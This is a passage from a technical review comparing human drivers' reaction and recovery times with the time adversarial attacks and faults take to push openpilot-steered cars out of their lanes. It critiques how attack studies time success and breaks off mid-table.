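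*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) compared five earlier simulator studies in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. Average braking times ranged from 1.04 seconds in a study where drivers followed closely to 3.32 seconds in one where they started five seconds behind. A model that accumulated looming accounted for 77% of the variation between the averages. Five averages are a small basis for a model, but they show that even reaction time to a surprise depends heavily on how quickly the situation develops.

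In a simulator experiment, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h. On the first drive, cruise control only held the speed, so participants had to brake whenever the van did. On the second, adaptive cruise control normally braked for them, but it silently failed on two of six occasions. Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than when they had ordinary cruise control. With either system, they braked later when the van slowed more gently.

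Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested two explanations for the extra delay with adaptive cruise control. One is that drivers expect some looming even when the system works, because the gap always shrinks a little before the car brakes. Only looming beyond that amount then counts as evidence of a fault. The other is that monitoring makes drivers less alert, so the same evidence builds up more slowly. Both fit a simple equation for the accumulated evidence A:

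dA/dt = kε − m + noise

Here ε is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver expects. The gain k sets how strongly that difference counts, and m is all other evidence for or against braking. The driver brakes when A reaches 1. Under the first explanation ε is smaller, and under the second k is smaller.

The data did not settle which explanation was right. The reduced-alertness model fitted somewhat better, with a gain one third as high as in ordinary cruise control, but it predicted that the extra delay would shrink markedly when the van braked harder, and the experiment did not confirm this. When asked what had first alerted them, nine of the 49 drivers had not noticed any failure, while 27 mentioned that the car had not braked as they expected, which favours the explanation based on expectations.

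Either process could delay a driver's response when lane centering fails. A driver who has often seen the car drift a little and correct itself may mistake the start of a real failure for normal behavior. This would also fit the late responses of the high-trust drivers on the Swedish test track. The delay would be longest for gradual faults, because more of the drift would look like ordinary wandering.

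Experiencing a failure changes what drivers expect. In the cruise-control experiment, drivers braked sooner at the second failure than at the first, although repetition made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control. This supports the suspicion that participants in the study by Mole and colleagues, who faced a fault in every trial, reacted faster than drivers on the road would.

In a separate simulator study, McDonald and colleagues examined silent and announced failures in platooning, in which automated vehicles follow one another closely. Models based on looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's view, described the drivers' responses better than models with a conventional reaction time. However, looming cannot simply replace reaction time when analyzing lane drifts, because a lane line does not grow in the driver's view. The corresponding signals would be the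 car's heading and its distance from the line.

### Surprise as a common measure

These different signals can all be compared by how much they surprise the driver. Surprise is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to an event. If a driver thinks there is a one in ten chance of seeing the car 20 centimetres off centre, the surprise is −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3. If a driver has only ever seen the car hold the middle of its lane and puts the chance at one in a thousand, the surprise is 6.9, so the same offset provides three times as much evidence of a fault. A model can add up surprise over time, whether it comes from a looming van or a drifting lane line.

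The models in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* apply this to the behaviour of other road users. Using them for lane centering would require estimating what drivers expect from their own car, which probably depends on the model of car and how long they have used it.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) combines looming and accumulated surprise in one model. The simulated driver cannot detect looming below a certain rate, so it misses small differences in speed at long distances. The driver follows a plan and keeps checking how well it suits the way the situation is likely to develop. Signs that the plan is unsuitable add up as surprise. The driver looks for an entirely new plan, such as braking or swerving, only when the total passes a threshold.

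Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to human data on how drivers respond to a braking car ahead and to an oncoming car that cuts across their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a car that fails to give way at an intersection. The model closely reproduced drivers' responses, including when they acted and whether they braked or steered, whereas a reaction-time formula can predict only when a response begins.

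A supervising driver plans to let the car steer, and a slow drift at first gives little reason to change that plan. But the drivers in all three of these conflicts were steering manually, and the danger came from another vehicle. Only Mole and colleagues report response times in seconds across a wide range of severities for a car that slowly leaves its lane under partial automation, and their 20 participants were waiting for something to go wrong.

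## How attack studies measure time to success

Security researchers usually judge an attack on lane centering by its success time, which runs from the start of the attack's effect to a chosen endpoint, in most studies the moment the car touches the lane line. They then compare this time with a driver reaction allowance, usually 2.5 seconds. Studies differ on when timing starts and stops, and the comparison depends heavily on both.

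*Dirty Road Can Attack*, which Takami Sato, Junjie Shen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2021, set the pattern for later studies. Later papers still rely on its timing, although it tested versions of openpilot from about 2019 and 2020. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), for example, repeats its finding that the attack can make a car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

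### Eighty scenarios from recorded drives

The researchers started with 40 ten-second recordings of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads. For each one, they simulated how the car would have moved under an attack to the left and an attack to the right, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, in less than 2.5 seconds. These are the distances from a centred Toyota RAV4 to the lane line.

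The three versions of the attack differed in how easily a driver could spot them. The least conspicuous succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%) and averaged 0.903 seconds. The other two succeeded in every scenario, with average times of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. On two older versions of openpilot, the average times were 0.919 and 0.940 seconds, and the success rate fell to 90% on one of them.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* measures time to success from the frame in which the attack is seven metres ahead of the car. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in about a quarter of a second. The measurement ends when the car is first far enough from the path it would have followed without the attack.

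When this timing starts, the driver cannot yet feel or see any change in the car's motion. On the highway, if the steering turned at a steady rate, the car would be only about nine centimetres off its path after 0.45 seconds, but about 73 centimetres off after 0.9 seconds.

The endpoint also differs slightly from touching the line, because the researchers measured deviation from the car's unattacked path, not from the lane centre. If the car was 20 centimetres right of centre, an attack to the left counts as a success 20 centimetres before the car reaches the line, and an attack to the right counts only once the car is 20 centimetres past it. Each recording appears once in each direction, so these errors should largely cancel in the mean, but an individual success time may be too short or too long.

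### What the car's speed and steering limit contribute

The mean of about 0.9 seconds is close to the shortest time in which the car could have reached the lane line. The earlier rough calculation for consecutive bad camera frames, which assumes openpilot's maximum steering rate, gives about 0.75 seconds on a local road at 45 mph and about 0.8 seconds on a highway at 65 mph. The attack evidently kept the steering near its limit most of the time, so a stronger attack probably couldn't have been much faster.

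*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, a preliminary study from 2020, reports how long the attack took to move the car 0.745 metres sideways in three highway scenarios, two from recordings and one from a simulator. It took 0.9 seconds at 78 mph, 1.0 seconds at 65 mph and 1.3 seconds at 45 mph. The paper's summary gives only the slowest time, 1.3 seconds.

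If the steering turns at a constant rate, the sideways distance grows with v²t³, where v is the car's speed and t the time. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is then proportional to v to the power of −2/3. Starting from 0.9 seconds at 78 mph, this predicts

- at 65 mph: 0.9 × (78/65)^(2/3) ≈ 1.02 seconds
- at 45 mph: 0.9 × (78/45)^(2/3) ≈ 1.30 seconds

Both predictions match the reported times. With only three scenarios, the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the car's speed explains most of the difference in times between scenarios. The same rule gives about 1.8 seconds at 28 mph. A success time from a highway therefore cannot be applied directly to a slow street, although the lane line is usually closer to the car there.

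### Weaker attacks and the failures left out of the mean

*WIP*, a February 2021 work-in-progress paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, also reports times for weaker versions of the attack. One succeeded in 93.8% of the scenarios, with a mean time to success of 1.28 seconds. An even weaker one succeeded in 76.3%, with a mean of 1.63 seconds.

These means cover only the successful cases, which makes the weaker attacks look faster than they were. In the weakest version, 61 of the 80 attacks succeeded. The other 19 did not move the car far enough within 2.5 seconds, and some might never have done so. Even if each of them had succeeded just after the limit, the mean over all 80 would have been

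(61 × 1.63 + 19 × 2.5) / 80 ≈ 1.84 seconds

This is a minimum, about 0.2 seconds above the published figure. The correction hardly matters for the strong attacks, because at most two of the 80 cases are missing.

The 2.5-second limit also affects the success rate. The weakest version's successes took 1.63 seconds on average, so at least some took longer than 1.5 seconds, the average reaction time in the California Highway Patrol's driving guide. Those would have counted as failures under a 1.5-second limit. The full-strength attack's success rate depends much less on the limit.

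### Ten trials in a real car

The researchers also tested whether a real car's other safety features would prevent a collision. They installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it along a dead-end road at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage. They injected the attack's effect in software, at the output of the lane detector, and put nothing on the road surface.

Cardboard boxes just outside the lane represented barriers and oncoming traffic. The car hit them in all ten trials with the attack, five times with its front and five with its side. In ten trials without the attack, it never touched them.

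The lane departure warning did not trigger because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The Camry's own forward collision warning came on in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before contact. The automatic emergency brakes did not activate in any trial. The researchers inferred from the owner's manual that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely.

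The trials are good evidence that a wrong lane detection can steer a real car into something beside the lane without the car's own systems stopping it. But the fault started in software, so the trials do not test whether the attack would fool a moving car's camera on the road, as *Dirty Road Can Attack* acknowledges. The 0.46 seconds is counted back from contact with the boxes, not forward from the start of the effect, so it is not an attack success time.

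### Whether people notice the attack in advance

A driver who found the road surface suspicious could take over before the car began to swerve. Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people online to find out how many would. Participants saw still images from a driver's viewpoint, taken 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the attack would succeed, and were asked at each one whether they would take over from the lane-centering system. The last image came just before the attack began to take effect.

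Even with the most conspicuous version, fewer than 25% of respondents said they would have taken over by then. Fewer than 20% said they would have done so at least 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded. For the two less conspicuous versions, that share was below 15%, similar to the share for an ordinary road patch.

Most participants in the survey did not regard the road surface as a reason to intervene. The survey used still images, so it could not measure how quickly they would respond once the car moved. It also accepted only people who would leave the system in control on the ordinary road, which excluded the most cautious. The researchers acknowledge that this filter may have biased the sample and that online participants may not represent normal drivers.

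They also considered whether the attack's appearance might make drivers more alert and quicker to react. They thought this would make little difference, because the attack takes effect only about a second before it succeeds. Of that second, they allow 0.75 seconds for the physical response, which leaves 0.25 seconds for perception. But this division, which comes from the driver handbook, is too rigid, because the fastest driver in BMW's highway experiment noticed a drift and started to steer in a total of 0.417 seconds.

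A later study, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), had 60 people watch videos of simulated drives and press the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They missed the attack in 80% of trials in clear weather and 85% on a wet road. In clear weather without an attack, they gave no alert in 86% of trials, so they reacted only slightly more often when there was an attack. The simulator's own driving function steered the car, at no more than about 6 mph in the attack videos. Like the still images, the videos tested whether people notice something odd on the road, not whether they can correct a swerve.

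None of these experiments measured a driver trying to recover from the attack. Some simulations include a modelled driver, but researchers set its reaction time in advance. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), for instance, the simulated driver acts 2.5 seconds after an alert or an anomaly.

### From the lane line to a crash

A car can touch a lane line without crashing. When the road-patch attack succeeds, the car's mirror is over the line, but its tyres are probably still inside the lane. In BMW's experiment, several cars crossed the line with a wheel, and no harm resulted.

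*Dirty Road Can Attack* includes a simulation of the attack in two settings, a highway with a concrete barrier and a local road with an oncoming truck. The researchers started the car from 18 positions in each setting and repeated each start ten times. The car crashed in every run. The simulation had no driver to take over, so the runs show that the attack can steer a car out of its lane and into a collision. They don't show that a driver would fail to prevent one.

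*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies memory faults that corrupt the stored values of openpilot's neural network, rather than an attack on the road. For a simulated car travelling at 35 mph, it reports separate average times until a hazard, usually the car leaving its lane, and until an accident, usually a side collision.

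| Fault | Time to hazard | Time to accident |
|---|---|---|
| Steering left | 2.17 s | 2.86 s |
| Steering right | 1.32 s | 2.93 s |

Both faults cause a hazard before 2.5 seconds and an accident after it. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react is too late to keep the car from crossing the lane line but still has about 0.4 seconds to prevent the collision, which may or may not be enough. The choice of endpoint can therefore change whether a fault is judged to leave the driver enough time.

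Zhao and colleagues do not say when they started timing, though it was presumably when the fault began. They triggered steering faults when the car was already close to a lane boundary, which shortens the time to hazard. Some runs had a different hazard, such as following another car too closely, and not every hazard led to an accident. The difference between the two averages is therefore only a rough estimate of how long a car takes to go from the lane boundary to a collision.

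### How later studies set the clock

Some later studies reuse the earlier criterion in settings it does not fit well. *LanEvil* (2024) and its successor, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), examine how natural features such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks mislead lane detection. Both count a failure when the car deviates by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. This rule combines the handbook's reaction time for braking with the room beside a RAV4 in a narrow local lane, but both studies attribute it to US traffic policy and apply it to a simulated Audi.

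The 2026 benchmark also applied the rule to LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. The failure rate was 77.5% with the illusions and 11.25% without them. The illusions made a large difference, but deviations of 0.285 metres also occurred fairly often without them. Without such a baseline, a reader could mistake ordinary wandering for the effect of an attack.

The benchmark's rates are also hard to convert into times. In its openpilot tests, road damage caused an excessive deviation in 92.31% of frames. A car that has drifted out of its lane stays out for many frames, so the frames are not independent attempts, and the percentage does not show how soon the car first reached the limit.

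The shadow study uses more serious endpoints. The researchers measure the time from when openpilot 0.9.5 first detects a shadow pattern as a lane line to when the car reaches the outcome they set for that scenario, such as running off the road during a turn or colliding with an oncoming vehicle. They call this interval the "reaction time", although it measures the car's progress and not a person's response, and compare it with 2.5 seconds.

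*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts counting the driver's reaction time much later, when the car issues a lane departure warning or comes within half a metre of the line. By then, a car that began in the middle of a highway lane may have drifted about a third of the way to the line. Two further studies, *AD²* (2026) and *ReasonBreak* (2026), evaluate driving models that do far more than detect lanes. They measure deviations or incidents but don't compare them with a reaction time.

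| Study | System | Clock starts | Endpoint | Assumed reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dirty Road Can Attack* | openpilot 0.5.9, 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 | Frame with the attack 7 m ahead | 0.735 m or 0.285 m from the unattacked path | 2.5 s |
| *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* | openpilot 0.9.5 | First false lane line | Leaving the road or a collision | 2.5 s |
| Chen and colleagues | openpilot 0.9.7 | Lane warning, or under 0.5 m from the line (driver's clock) | Leaving the lane or a side collision | 2.5 s, varied from 1.0 to 3.5 s |
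| Zhao and colleagues | openpilot 0.8.9 and 0.10.3 | Not defined, presumably the start of the fault | Hazard and accident, timed separately | None |
| *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* | openpilot and LMDrive | Apparently a start point 5–10 m before the illusion | 0.285 m deviation | 2.5 s |
| *AD²* | Transfuser and Interfuser | Deviation recorded every 0.05 s | Distance from the lane centre, no fixed limit | Not part of the measure |
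| *ReasonBreak* | Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | Incidents counted over a drive | Collision, leaving the road or wrong lane | Not part of the measure |

Four of the seven studies use 2.5 seconds, but they apply it to different intervals. In the road-patch study, it covers the time from the attack's first effect on the software to the driver's response. Chen and colleagues start it only after a warning or once the car visibly approaches the line. A driver allowed the same 2.5 seconds would therefore start to steer considerably later in their simulation than in the road-patch study.

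*AD²* records the car's distance from the lane centre at every step. This is more flexible than a single success time because another researcher can choose any lane width or endpoint and work out how long the car took to get there.

### Tests on current driving models

The lane detectors in the road-patch study were small neural networks with 1.6 to 4.2 million parameters, the values set by training. Cinque, a recent production model for openpilot described in *Lao Siji* (2026), has about 382 million parameters and plans the car's path directly from camera images. A larger model is not necessarily harder to fool, but an attack that bends detected lane lines may have a different effect, or none, on a model that no longer steers by them.

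The physical part of the earlier result should carry over better to the new model, because the car's speed and the enforced steering limits matter whichever model is steering. It is uncertain how easily something on the road could make that model request the wrong steering for long enough.

Tests on newer versions of openpilot often introduce a fault directly, so they show its effects but not whether a camera image could cause it. Chen and colleagues altered the path curvature that version 0.9.7 had predicted, using values from the earlier attack research. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the network's memory.

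For version 0.10.3, Zhao and colleagues report a hazard after 2.83 seconds on average and an accident after 5.88. These times come from faults chosen to make the car accelerate, so they cannot be compared directly with the steering times for the older version and do not show that newer software fails more slowly. Half of the runs included a lane departure, but none ended in a side collision.

Other driving models show similar problems in simulation, but the results are harder to express in seconds. In *ReasonBreak*, misleading text inputs caused three or four additional collisions, depending on which input the researchers altered. The Alpamayo models left the road so often without an attack that the attack's effect on road departures was unclear.

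An attack can make one part of a driving system fail without changing the car's path. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks caused more than 70% of objects to go undetected but could have no effect on the complete driving system. Later stages, such as tracking an object over time, can compensate for errors in individual images. Researchers therefore need to run the whole system to support a claim about timing.

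Results from openpilot also don't necessarily apply to commercial cars. *Dirty Road Can Attack* tested only openpilot, because its code was open, and does not establish whether Tesla's or General Motors' systems are vulnerable. The shadow study used a 2022 Honda Civic, which hit cardboard barriers, but a separate device running openpilot steered it. The lane markings were also only 1.6 metres apart, less than half the width of a standard highway lane. Li and colleagues timed two carmakers' own systems on a test track, but those cars drifted out of bends without any attack.

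## How to compare the attack's time with the driver's time

To tell whether the driver can prevent harm, we have to put the attack's time and the driver's time on one timeline, because they end at different events and may start at different moments. If an attack takes 0.9 seconds and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the 0.9 seconds run until the car touches the lane line, while the 2.5 seconds run only until the driver first moves the wheel or pedal, when the car is still drifting.

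### One timeline for the car and the driver

Xugui Zhou and colleagues draw such a timeline in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. It has five points:

1. The attack or fault begins.
2. The driver senses that something is wrong, or the car detects it.
3. The driver starts to act.
4. The correction is complete.
5. The hazard occurs.

Zhou and colleagues call the interval from the start of the attack to the hazard the time to hazard. The attack succeeds if the hazard occurs before the driver acts, and also if it occurs while the driver is still correcting. The driver therefore succeeds only if

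noticing time + reaction time + recovery time < time to hazard

Suppose the hazard would occur after 2.0 seconds. If the driver notices the fault after 0.4 seconds, takes another 1.0 second to start steering and then needs 0.4 seconds to stop the drift, the correction ends after 1.8 seconds, just in time. If the driver notices the fault only after 0.8 seconds and the other two times stay the same, the correction ends after 2.2 seconds, which is too late.

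Engineers use similar reasoning for faults in electronics. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) describes a "fault tolerant time interval", the shortest time from a fault to a possible failure if no safety mechanism acts. Within that interval, the system must detect the fault and reach a controlled state. In a silent failure of lane centering, the driver has to do both. Attack studies usually publish the average time, but engineers use the shortest because a mechanism just fast enough for the average fault will be too slow for many others.

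#### The same start

Zhou and colleagues measure the driver's reaction time from when the driver senses the problem, but they compare it with a time to hazard measured from the start of the attack. The comparison is valid only if the driver notices the problem almost at once, as the driver in their simulation does. If the car drifts gradually, a real driver may need seconds to notice.

Other researchers have started timing at an alert. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, introduced faults into an early version of openpilot. The average time from the first alert to the hazard was always longer than 1.8 seconds, the figure they used for drivers' average reaction time, so they concluded that drivers should have enough time to take control. But an interval of 1.9 seconds would also be longer than that figure, and it would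 leave the average driver only a tenth of a second to recover and fall short of the 2.5-second allowance.

Timing from an alert also leaves out failures that trigger no alert. In the main set of simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 1,197 of the 1,201 hazards occurred without one. The dashboard display is also an unreliable starting point. Yang and colleagues estimate that the displays of production cars reported the lane as undetected in only 47% of the seconds in which the lane markings were hard to perceive. Nobody outside the manufacturers can observe what those systems perceive, so the researchers inferred the figure from the agreement among the display, a second camera's confidence and the driver's steering.

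The first sideways movement is a better common starting point because it occurs in every drift, with or without an alert. BMW's highway experiment timed its drivers from that moment. An attack study that records the car's position over time can also measure from there.

#### The same endpoint

A fair comparison uses the same endpoint for the attack and the driver. If the attack is timed until the car reaches the lane line, the driver succeeds only by keeping the car inside the line. If it is timed until a collision, the driver has longer and may succeed even after the car crosses the line. The time to the lane line alone therefore doesn't show that drivers would be too late to prevent a crash.

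### The latest useful response

For a chosen endpoint, a simple calculation gives the latest moment at which the driver can start to steer and still avoid it. Suppose a fault accelerates a centred car sideways at a steady rate a. After a time t, the car has moved at²/2 and is drifting at a speed of at. The driver then steers back, so that the car accelerates towards the middle of the lane at a rate b. Before the drift stops, the car covers a further distance of (at)²/(2b). If the car has room D before the line and stops exactly at it, then

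at²/2 + (at)²/(2b) = D

and the latest useful response is

t = √(2D/a) × √(b/(a + b))

The first square root is the time the car would take to reach the line if nobody steered. The second is always less than one and shortens that time to allow for the distance the car covers during recovery.

Suppose an attack accelerates a Toyota RAV4 sideways at a = 1 metre per second squared, and the driver's steering slows that drift at b = 3 metres per second squared. The RAV4 has 0.735 metres of room beside it in a highway lane, so with no correction it reaches the line after 1.21 seconds. To keep it from crossing, the driver has to start steering within 1.05 seconds. By then the car has moved 0.55 metres and is drifting at 1.05 metres per second, and it moves another 0.18 metres before the drift stops.

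The drift ends 0.35 seconds after the driver starts to steer, or 1.40 seconds after the fault began. Without correction, the car would have reached the line at 1.21 seconds, but the driver still succeeds because steering back slows the car's approach to the line. The time to hazard in the success condition must therefore come from a run in which the driver steers. Using the 1.21 seconds from an uncorrected run would require the driver to act by 0.91 seconds, which is earlier than necessary.

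The next table gives the results for other faults, with b still at 3 metres per second squared.

| Sideways acceleration of the fault | Highway: car reaches line | Highway: latest useful response | Local road: car reaches line | Local road: latest useful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 m/s² | 2.47 s | 2.38 s | 1.54 s | 1.48 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.71 s | 1.59 s | 1.07 s | 0.99 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.21 s | 1.05 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
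| 3 m/s² | 0.70 s | 0.49 s | 0.44 s | 0.31 s |

Recovery hardly matters in a gentle fault, but it takes almost a third of the available time in the most severe one. BMW's drivers, who responded to abrupt drifts in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, would all have reacted in time to the two gentlest faults on the highway, but only the very quickest would have reacted in time to the most severe fault.

A driver who steers back gently has to start sooner. With b = 1 instead of 3, the latest useful response in the 1 m/s² highway example falls from 1.05 to 0.86 seconds. If the car drifts at a constant speed, the driver can wait until closer to the moment it reaches the line, because it does not gain sideways speed while the driver reacts. A car that drifts at 0.52 metres per second reaches the highway line after 1.41 seconds, and a driver who steers back at 3 m/s² can wait until 1.33 seconds.

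The same reasoning applies to the 0.9 seconds per metre on comma.ai's *Safety* page. If the driver steers back just as hard, √(b/(a + b)) is about 0.71, so the driver has to act within about 0.64 seconds to keep the car from moving more than a metre sideways.

#### Steering takes time to build up

The formula assumes that the car starts to accelerate back towards the lane centre as soon as the driver moves the wheel. But the driver needs time to turn the wheel, and the car needs time to respond. In the simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues, the first correction peaked an average of 0.64 seconds after takeover.

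If the sideways acceleration in the example changes evenly from 1 m/s² outward to 3 m/s² inward over 0.64 seconds, the latest useful response moves earlier, from 1.05 to about 0.78 seconds. That is 0.43 seconds before the unattended car would reach the line, close to the half-second limit Mole and colleagues used for unsafe takeovers. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since their simulated car was slower and had no width, but it suggests that a driver needs a reserve of roughly half a second.

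The build-up can take less than 0.64 seconds. That average includes many gentle faults, and a driver who sees the lane line approaching may turn the wheel faster. A faster turn leaves more time for noticing but also makes overshooting into the next lane easier.

#### What recovery looks like in traffic

Recordings of ordinary driving also show that danger can keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two thirds involved the carmakers' own systems and the rest openpilot. After removing planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, they looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off.

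In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A conflict counted as resolved once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level or the car had stopped closing in. Wang and Zhou estimate that the typical conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve. About a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

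These times start when the automation switches off, which is usually close to the driver's first action (a median of 0.08 seconds earlier). They can't be used as recovery times for steering, because slowing down behind another car takes longer than stopping a sideways drift of a metre per second, many of the situations were not urgent, and the vehicle ahead may have kept braking. The recordings do show that a driver's first input can come well before the danger starts to recede.

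#### Other names for the same deadline

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure how dangerous a traffic situation is, defines the "time to maneuver" as the latest time at which a given manoeuvre still avoids a collision. This is called the "time to steer" for steering and the "time to brake" for braking. The "time to react" is the longest of these times across all the manoeuvres considered. If none of them can still prevent the collision, its value is minus infinity.

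The formula above gives a time to steer, with the lane line in place of another road user. In a potential collision, a driver who can no longer steer clear of a parked car may still be able to stop before reaching it, so the time to react can be longer than the time to steer. These metrics give a deadline for starting a manoeuvre, but they don't include the driver's own delay, so they don't show whether a person can meet that deadline.

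### The errors in comparing 0.9 seconds with 2.5 seconds

The comparison in *Dirty Road Can Attack* contains some errors that overstate the danger of the attack and others that understate it.

Counting contact with the lane line as harm overstates the danger. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the car crossed a lane line about once every two seconds even without an attack, yet no hazard or accident followed. The danger also depends on what lies beyond the line. In one set of these simulations, faults that steered right took the car out of its lane and led to an accident in all 240 runs. Faults that steered left took it out of its lane in 90 runs but led to only one accident. The road curved left, and the car had started in a lane closer to the guardrail on the right.

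A little extra room gives the driver much more time to respond. If the hazard in the 1 m/s² highway example is a barrier 1.5 metres beyond the line, the latest time for a useful response rises from 1.05 to 1.83 seconds, and all of BMW's drivers responded sooner than that.

Allowing 2.5 seconds for a driver who is watching the road also overstates the danger, because BMW's attentive drivers began to steer at least a second sooner. This matters most for attacks that take about 1 to 2.5 seconds.

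Leaving out recovery, by contrast, overstates how long the driver has to act. The road-patch attack turns the steering progressively further, so the car's sideways acceleration grows. If it grows evenly and brings the car to the highway line after 0.9 seconds, a driver who can immediately accelerate the car the other way at 3 m/s² has to act within about 0.7 seconds to keep it from crossing. Allowing for the time steering takes to build up would make the deadline even earlier.

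The comparison also understates the danger when the driver looks at a phone or, like some drivers on the Swedish test track, watches the road but never steers.

The two times also start at different points. The attack's time starts before the car has moved noticeably, but the driver can't begin to react until there is a noticeable sign that something is wrong. Leaving out this delay understates the danger, though in such a fast attack it can be only a few tenths of a second.

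For the road-patch attack, these corrections narrow the gap but don't close it. The published figures suggest that the driver is 1.6 seconds too late. Against the 0.7-second deadline, BMW's fastest driver would have been about 0.3 seconds early and the slowest about 0.7 seconds late. So the attack would probably push the car over the line before many, but not all, attentive drivers could prevent it. The 0.9-second figure doesn't show how many of those cases would end in a crash, which depends on the road.

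### Replacing two averages with a probability

Even with matching starts and endpoints, two averages can give the wrong answer, because neither drivers nor faults are all alike. The more useful quantity is the probability that the driver's response time exceeds the latest useful response:

P(response time > latest useful response)

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that 20% of responses to a steering fault take 0.6 seconds, 40% take 1.0 second, 30% take 1.4 seconds, and the remaining 10%, from drivers who are looking away, take 5 seconds. The average response time is 1.44 seconds. Suppose also that the time available to respond varies from fault to fault, as follows.

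| Latest useful response | Share of faults | Responses that come too late | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 1.2 s | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3.0 s | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Comparing averages does not show how often drivers respond in time. The average latest useful response is 2.0 seconds, more than half a second longer than the average response time, yet drivers are too late in 35% of cases. A driver who always takes 2.5 seconds is slower than the average latest useful response, but would still be in time for half of the faults.

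The example does not account for drivers responding sooner to severe faults than to gentle ones. If the three attentive groups each respond 0.2 seconds sooner to the most severe faults, the share of late responses to those faults falls from 80% to 40%, and the total falls from 35% to 25%. A calculation for real cars would need response times for each severity of fault, because a single distribution for all faults would give the wrong times for severe ones.

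Mole and colleagues estimated unsafe takeovers this way. In their two examples of a car continuing straight in a bend, most of the predicted responses leave between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to spare. That is why one more second of delay raised the risk so steeply. An average response time would have shown only that drivers had become one second slower.

To do the same for an attack, researchers would need both the full range of paths the car takes under attack and response times from drivers facing similar drifts. Neither is available for the road-patch attack.

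### Simulated drivers and steering faults

Simulations can include both the fault and a driver who tries to correct it. But the researchers have to choose what the driver notices and how long the driver takes to react, and the results depend heavily on both choices.

Zhou and colleagues simulated openpilot 0.8.9 in a car travelling at 60 mph and approaching a slower one. Their simulated driver noticed certain anomalies within a hundredth of a second and acted 2.5 seconds later. The fault stopped as soon as the driver acted. They ran 240 simulations for each kind of fault.

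When the fault affected only the steering, the hazard came after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, depending on the fault's direction and strength. The driver prevented none of these hazards. This was almost inevitable, because the driver was assumed to act after 2.5 seconds, about 0.9 seconds later than even the slowest of these averages. Recovery played no part, since the hazard occurred before the driver acted. A driver who took 1.4 seconds, the slowest time in BMW's experiment, would have acted before the average hazard time for some of these faults and after it for others. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that drivers cannot easily stop a steering attack therefore depends on their 2.5-second assumption.

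Faults that affected only the car's speed took longer to become dangerous, so the driver had a chance to respond. In one set of runs with unwanted acceleration, the driver prevented the original hazard 83% of the time, but new hazards arose in 67% of the runs. For example, a car might stop in the middle of its lane, where another could hit it. A correction finished in time can therefore still create a new danger. In a lane drift, the driver could steer back so hard that the car leaves the lane on the other side.

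In another set of runs, the faulty commands stayed within openpilot's normal limits, and the simulated driver prevented only one hazard. Lack of time does not explain every failure, because unwanted acceleration took an average of 5 seconds to cause a hazard, twice the driver's reaction time. But the simulated driver responded only to alerts, to commands beyond the limits and to a car travelling well above its set speed. It had no rule for a car getting too close to the lane line, which a real person watching the road would have seen. These runs are therefore weak evidence about whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

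#### Six reaction times

Chen and colleagues gave their simulated driver such a rule. The chosen reaction time starts at a lane departure warning or when the predicted distance to a line falls below half a metre. When that time has passed, the driver steers back to the middle of the lane. Other triggers, such as a collision warning or a dangerously short gap to the car ahead, make the driver brake.

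The simulations covered six reaction times, with the driver as the only safety mechanism. The faults affected the steering, the measured distance to the car ahead, or both. Without any intervention, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that the driver prevented.

| Reaction time | Steering fault | Distance fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.8% |
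| 1.5 s | 55.8% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
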